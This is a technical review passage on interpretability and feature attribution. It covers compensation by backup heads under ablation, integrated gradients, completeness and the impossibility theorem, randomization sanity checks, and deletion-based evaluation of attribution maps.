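In the example at the start of this section, the direct contributions were 1, 6 and −2, with the 6 from the head and the −2 from the MLP, and the logit was 5. Removing the head can change the logit by an amount other than 6, because the MLP reads the stream after the head has written to it. If removing the head shifts the MLP's contribution from −2 to +1, the logit becomes 1 + 1 = 2, not 5 − 6 = −1. The head's direct effect is then 6 and its total effect is 3, although the direct contributions sum exactly to the logit both before and after the removal.

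Removing the head also changes the normalization. Even if the MLP did not respond, the remaining vector would be (−2, 6), which RMSNorm divides by 4.47 instead of 10, so the logit would be −2.24 instead of −1.

This kind of compensation occurs in real models. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers write the correct name to the output in the IOI task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the lead dropped by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had helped preserve the lead.

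A score computed on the intact model can miss backup heads entirely. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and removal effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first and rank the others by how much their removal effects grow. This ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with an accuracy of 0.941 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Changes in normalization did not explain the result, because the accuracy rose to 0.983 when they held the normalization divisors fixed.

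### Reaction or fixed coupling?

Gong and colleagues describe removing a component as activating dormant backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no such activation is needed, because the later component always opposes the earlier one with a fixed strength, and removing the earlier one takes away the signal the later one was opposing.

To distinguish the two accounts, they varied the earlier signal gradually. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in those neurons to different levels λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then tested whether the contribution of each later component followed a straight line:

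contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight to the signal, and one with a positive γ is a relay. The MLP in the example would be a counterweight with an own term of 1 and γ = −3, so it would contribute −2 at λ = 1 and +1 at λ = 0. At half the normal signal (λ = 0.5), it should contribute −0.5, whereas a component that switched on only after serious damage would still contribute about −2.

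The responses were close to linear. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Coupling tended to be stronger when the direction the later component reads more closely matched the direction the earlier one writes, a match that can be calculated from the weights without running the model.

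Results from Patrawala and colleagues suggest the same. When they scaled one layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly, and in many cases it turned into support when they removed the output. The opposition occurs in ordinary use, not only after damage. However, they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

The two accounts overlap, because a fixed linear coupling can look exactly like a dormant backup. For example, a component with an own term of 3 and γ = −3 contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 after the removal. Gong and colleagues also found that the response grew step by step as they removed more of the main heads. On present evidence, a fixed coupling explains most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, including seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach. But their main experiments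 cover one task at one position in the text, and the response levels off once the signal goes beyond that of the opposite answer.

The same dependence affects activation patching, which all these estimates are meant to match. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect includes interactions with the state of the other components. In the example, removing the MLP's contribution raises the logit by 2 if the head is present and lowers it by 1 if the head has already been removed. Both measurements are correct, so the MLP has no single total effect.

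### Integrated gradients between layers

The methods described so far credit components for an output. Researchers who map a model's internal connections also need to know how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* argues for measuring this influence with integrated gradients, taken along a straight line from a baseline activation to the actual one.

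The argument starts from completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, and adds a fifth axiom about coordinates. A hidden layer's activation is a vector that we can describe using any set of perpendicular axes. If we rotate the axes so that the vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, since the activation is zero along the others.

Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero. Let u measure distance along the diagonal and v the distance perpendicular to it, so that v is zero at both ends. If the next layer computes u · v, its output is also zero at both ends. On a path that raises the first coordinate and then the second, v falls below zero and comes back. The output's derivative with respect to v is u, which is larger on the way back, so v gets a score of ½ and u gets −½. On the straight line, v stays at zero, so both scores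 are zero.

This supports the straight line only if the same curve must be used for every choice of axes. The Shapley value uses different paths for each set of axes. In the rotated axes, only u differs from the baseline, so u gets all the credit and the axiom holds. The proof also relies on the claim that the first four axioms leave only averages over monotone paths, which needs an extra axiom, as explained in the section on integrated gradients.

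Apollo Research acknowledges that the choice of baseline is unsolved. Zero is simple, but a sigmoid turns zero into 0.5, so a zero baseline in one layer does not correspond to a zero baseline in the next. Average activations have a similar problem. If a layer squares its input and the inputs are −1 and 1, the average input is 0 but the average output is 1. In both cases, credit passed down through several layers would not add up.

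Averaging scores over many prompts can also hide important connections. If a connection scores 3 on one prompt and −3 on another, its average is 0 even though it matters on both. Apollo Research uses the root mean square instead, which gives 3, but the resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness.

The method is faster than removing features when there are many connections to score, but slower for a single connection. For two layers of 1,000 features each, testing every pair by removal takes a million forward passes, while integrated gradients with ten steps need about 10,000 forward and backward passes. One commenter on the post doubted that completeness was worth wanting and thought no sensible method could provide it. The reply was that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions.

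## Are attributions that add up more faithful to the model?

Adding up does not by itself make attributions more faithful to the model, because completeness fixes only the total of the scores. A method can reach the right total and still describe the model badly. In published comparisons, the methods with the smallest completeness errors are often not the best at identifying the features a model depends on.

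### One constraint on many scores

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a logit of 15 for an image with 150,528 features. A method that gives every feature a score of 15/150,528, or about 0.0001, is complete but reveals nothing about the model.

A similar trick makes any attribution complete. If three scores are 3, 2 and 1 and the output is 12, the gap is 6, and adding 2 to each score gives 5, 4 and 3. The completeness error falls to zero, but the deletion score doesn't change, because a deletion test uses only the order of the features. The adjusted scores usually violate the dummy axiom, because features that the model ignores also receive a share of the gap.

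Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring completeness without a baseline also contradicts the dummy axiom. If a function always outputs 5, for example, completeness requires the scores to total 5, but the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero.

Treating the scores as predictions also shows how little completeness requires. The sum of the scores for a group of features predicts how far the output will fall when those features return to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, the average squared error of such predictions over many different changes to the input. Completeness guarantees a correct prediction for only one change, the return of every feature to the baseline at once.

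The table applies this to x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6 and the baseline is zero.

| Features set to zero | Actual fall | Predicted by integrated gradients (3 and 3) | Predicted by input-times-gradient (6 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| x₂ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The complete scores match the change in the model's output only when both features are removed, while the incomplete scores match it when either feature is removed alone. No pair of scores can match it in all three cases, so which attribution is more faithful depends on which removal the user cares about.

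### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a person can infer about the model's behavior near the input from the scores alone. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

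The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is what it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value meet both conditions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- **The feature and the baseline:** The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood in question. An all-black image meets this condition for most pixels.
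- **The possible models:** The class of models is rich enough to combine the local behavior in question with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

When a model has one feature, completeness alone determines the feature's score, which is the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The table shows three continuous functions, each with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0.

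| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 − 4x up to x = 1, then x | 5 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The first two functions have the same score but change in opposite directions as x increases. The first and third are identical near the input but have scores of opposite sign. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every possible score and every local behavior the model class allows. When there are many features, they use models that depend on only one of them, so the two axioms again force that feature's score to equal the change in output from the baseline.

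### What "random guessing" means

Suppose a user has a rule that turns scores into a verdict, either "raising this feature raises the output" or "raising it lowers the output". The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models of the first kind. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability across all models of the second kind. The theorem states that for any such rule

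specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. "No better than random guessing" therefore applies to the worst models in the class, and doesn't imply that integrated gradients scores have the wrong sign half the time in trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, using simple functions such as *ax*² − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline inputs average zero and their squares average 0.75, the score at *x* = 1 is 0.25*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. The score and slope have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

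The general result gives an error rate between 25% and 50%, but it needs a further condition on the baseline's average that its statement omits. For example, with a single baseline at 0.866, whose square is also 0.75, the signs differ only about 1% of the time. A baseline near the input makes the score behave much like a slope.

The plain gradient is not complete, yet Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is always enough to determine whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Complete and linear methods can fail at this task. The theorem therefore shows the danger of inferring sensitivity from contribution. A score of 2 in the table correctly gives the rise in output from the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a slope. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this mistake in a study of clinical trials, where researchers took Shapley values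 near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

Completeness does not always cause this problem. In a bias-free ReLU network, input-times-gradient is complete, and dividing a nonzero feature's score by the feature's value gives the exact slope. The theorem does not apply to these networks because their output must scale with their input, so they cannot produce all the functions in the table.

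The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfy both of its axioms.

### Evidence from trained networks

The theorem does not show whether the scores are more informative for networks produced by real training. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the change in output.

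Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods did much better. On images, every method, including the gradient, was close to random.

The tabular results support the concern raised by the theorem. The image results are weaker evidence about completeness, because incomplete methods failed too. Each feature in those tests was a single pixel, and one pixel may affect the output too little for any method to rank its influence well.

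### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that if the output never changes faster than a known rate, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to check ten features for a specified level of influence, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They learn a score for each internal component of a language model. At each training step, they choose a random number k, largely preserve the k highest-scoring components, and replace most of the activity in the others with activity from a contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

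Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method because only the order of the scores matters, so the scores need not add up to a particular total. This argument is weak by itself. Subtracting the average from a set of integrated gradients scores also makes them incomplete, but it adds no information. The theorem still applies, because it covers every rule based on the original scores, including one that begins with this subtraction. Arora and colleagues give more weight to their other argument, that the method optimizes the user's task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had proposed.

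On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behavior, the learned scores reached 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring components and measures how well they preserve the original answer, which is close to the method's training objective. The result is good evidence for optimizing a well-defined task, but it does not show that the same scores would be useful for answering other questions. Arora and colleagues also criticize the benchmark's measure, which gives a random order about 0.25 and depends mostly on large sets of components.

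*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the x₁x₂ example, a single score of 6 for the pair correctly predicts all three rows of the table if removing either feature removes the whole score.

### Conserving credit while losing the class

A method can conserve credit at every layer and still produce nearly the same map for different outputs. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this problem by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, and testing whether the map changes. Randomizing the last layer changes the prediction, so an explanation of the prediction should change too.

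In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied the check to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small image classifier. Randomizing the later layers barely changed the maps from most methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. These included the z⁺ rule, which passes credit only to positive contributions, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. In VGG-16, the z⁺ rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

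The explanation for the z⁺ rule is that it multiplies the credit at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. For example, a cat unit might pass 70% of its credit to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while a dog unit passes 40% and 60%, with every lower layer repeating this pattern.

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
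| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Every pair sums to 1, so the rule conserves credit exactly. But each layer takes a weighted average, and repeated averaging removes the difference between the two starting points.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c · (γᵀv), a multiple of c. The later layers then affect only the overall scale of the attribution map, and normalizing the map for display removes that effect. The vector c still depends on the image through the earlier layers, so the map can look sensible even when it has lost the information about the class.

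The theorem describes an infinite product, but a network has finitely many layers. Convolutions also slow convergence, because credit from one position reaches only nearby positions. Skip connections should slow it too. If half the credit in the example stayed in place at each layer, 12% of the original difference would remain after five layers, instead of 0.2%. Even so, Sixt and colleagues found substantial convergence in ResNet-50.

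Negative credit can prevent convergence. If each layer passes down the cat unit's credit as (2, −1) and the dog unit's as (−1, 2), the credits after two layers are (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Each pair still sums to 1, but the two pairs are further apart. LRP's basic rule, which equals input-times-gradient in ReLU networks, has negative entries like these and does not converge. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative credit separately but lets each contribute to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well.

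Including some negative credit does not always prevent convergence. The LRP rule with shares of 2 and −1 still converged, and larger shares that avoided convergence produced noisy maps.

The argument also applies to Relevance Splitting, the ResNet method that combines the z⁺ rule with a positive split at each skip connection. Its score rose when Otsuki and colleagues used a signed rule near the output, as we would expect from this argument. Tests on photographs with a single main object may miss the problem, because a map of that object looks right whichever class the method is supposed to explain.

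The randomization results, including those collected by Sarpong and Commey, show no simple connection with completeness.

| | Map changes when the weights change | Map barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to add up | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | z⁺ rule |
| Not designed to add up | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation |

An explanation of the model must pass the check, but passing is not enough, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

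### Completeness errors and deletion scores

*LibraGrad* measured completeness errors and deletion scores on the same seven image transformers, and the table gives the averages. Lower completeness errors and higher deletion scores are better. Random attributions score 25.4 on the deletion test. "Libra" marks methods that use the repaired gradient.

| Method | Completeness error | Deletion score |
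|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 8.3 | 30.7 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution forward | 199.1 | 42.0 |
| CP-LRP | 216.1 | 39.8 |
| Libra FullGrad | 0.0 | – |
| Libra FullGrad+ | – | 64.2 |

Among the five methods with both measurements, the two with the smallest errors have the lowest deletion scores. CP-LRP's average error is 35 times that of integrated gradients, mainly because its error on one model, EVA2-S, was 1,233. Yet on that model, CP-LRP beat integrated gradients on the deletion test by 48.0 to 34.8.

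The two measures also diverge on CLIP-H. Input-times-gradient had its smallest error there, 1.3, but its deletion score was only 31.4, close to the 28.0 for random attributions. AttnLRP had a larger error, 2.9, but a much better deletion score, 46.7.

Libra FullGrad is the only method with zero error, but the deletion comparison does not include it. Libra FullGrad+ scored best in that comparison, but it adds up maps from many layers and so counts the same credit repeatedly. In a bias-free network, dividing every score by the number of layers would make Libra FullGrad+ complete without changing the order of the patches.

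Libra FullGrad's score is missing, but it would probably be about 45. The method adds bias terms to the repaired input-times-gradient, which scored 45.1, and those terms made almost no difference in the FullGrad+ ablation. If that estimate is right, most of FullGrad+'s lead comes from combining layers. Grabska-Barwińska reached a similar conclusion for convolutional networks, where making a ResNet-50 complete did not improve its best maps.

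The repairs did improve input-times-gradient, raising its deletion score from 30.7 to 45.1, by changing how it divides credit among the patches. The restored total cannot explain the gain, because adding a constant to the original scores would also have corrected the total but left the deletion score at 30.7.

*LibraGrad* uses completeness error to check the theory and the code. This is sensible because if a method's attributions should add up but do not, either the implementation is wrong or the numerical approximation is too coarse.

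### What happens when a test removes a feature

These comparisons assume that a deletion test measures faithfulness, but the result depends on how the test removes features. Painting pixels black creates the misleading edges described earlier, and it does not remove the information in a patch that is already dark.

*LibraGrad* drops the patches' tokens from the transformer instead of painting the patches black, and keeps the correct position information for the remaining tokens. This also prevents the model from using a blackened patch as working space for other calculations. The method only works with models that accept missing tokens.

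Dropping a token also changes how the remaining tokens interact. If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The test then measures the effect of losing the patch together with the model's response to its absence, and later layers may compensate for some of the missing information.

The order of removal also matters. Removing the highest-scoring patches first tests whether the method found evidence for the predicted class. Removing the lowest-scoring patches first also tests negative scores, because patches that support a competing class should be removed early, and removing them may raise the prediction. *LibraGrad* mainly reports results for removing the highest-scoring patches first, so its headline results are weaker evidence about whether negative scores are right.

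### New cues after retraining

The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but the newly trained model can use features that the original did not. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest, the test removes it, and the new model learns to use the second. The new model is as accurate as the original, so the correct attribution appears worthless.

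The removed region can become a cue. If a method selects exactly the pixels of each object, the blank area keeps the object's outline, and a new model might learn to classify objects by their outlines. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information remains in the data, which can differ from how much the original model used. It also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a newly trained model at every removal level.

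### Human expectations

Comparing attribution maps with segmentation masks penalizes an accurate map if the model relies on the background, such as the water around a boat. *LibraGrad* acknowledges that this kind of evaluation lacks a strong theoretical justification and treats it as a sanity check.

Sarpong and Commey describe a better-controlled alternative in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label. The researchers first confirm that the model uses the word, then check whether the attribution ranks it highly. This gives them a known correct answer, but only for the kind of shortcut they planted.

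Expectations can also mislead when a feature helps the model without being related to what it predicts. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that age affects the disease or that the model is faulty.

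Haufe and colleagues report that integrated gradients, LRP and pixel-removal tests all assign importance to such features. They regard the standard axioms as sanity checks that do not define a correct explanation. However, a nonzero score for age is correct if the user only wants to know what the model computes, and becomes an error only when the user treats it as a fact about the disease.

### Do the tests agree?

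Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with each other, and that the best method on one measure is often the worst on another. The conflict was milder in the results that You and colleagues got on short film reviews, described earlier, where CP-LRP did better on one test and AttnLRP did better on the other.

The average deletion and segmentation scores in *LibraGrad* agree much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the 22 methods and variants tested. Half of these are repaired versions or variants of the same few methods, so the correlation may not hold more widely.

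Agreement is weaker within individual models. On SigLIP-L, AttnLRP scored 62.2 on the deletion test, compared with 32.8 for random attributions, but only 36.0 on segmentation, compared with 33.0 for random attributions. Its maps identified patches that the model relied on but barely located the object. The deletion result is more relevant to questions about the model.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several tests and reporting where the results differ. They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, including two items on evaluation. The checklist centers on five choices that can change the scores: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the integration path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for conserving credit.

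Reporting these choices would make results easier to compare, because an "integrated gradients" score may be computed with a black or a random baseline and with 20 or 1,000 steps. But the checklist doesn't show which test suits a user's purpose, and two studies that report every item on it could still rank the same methods differently.
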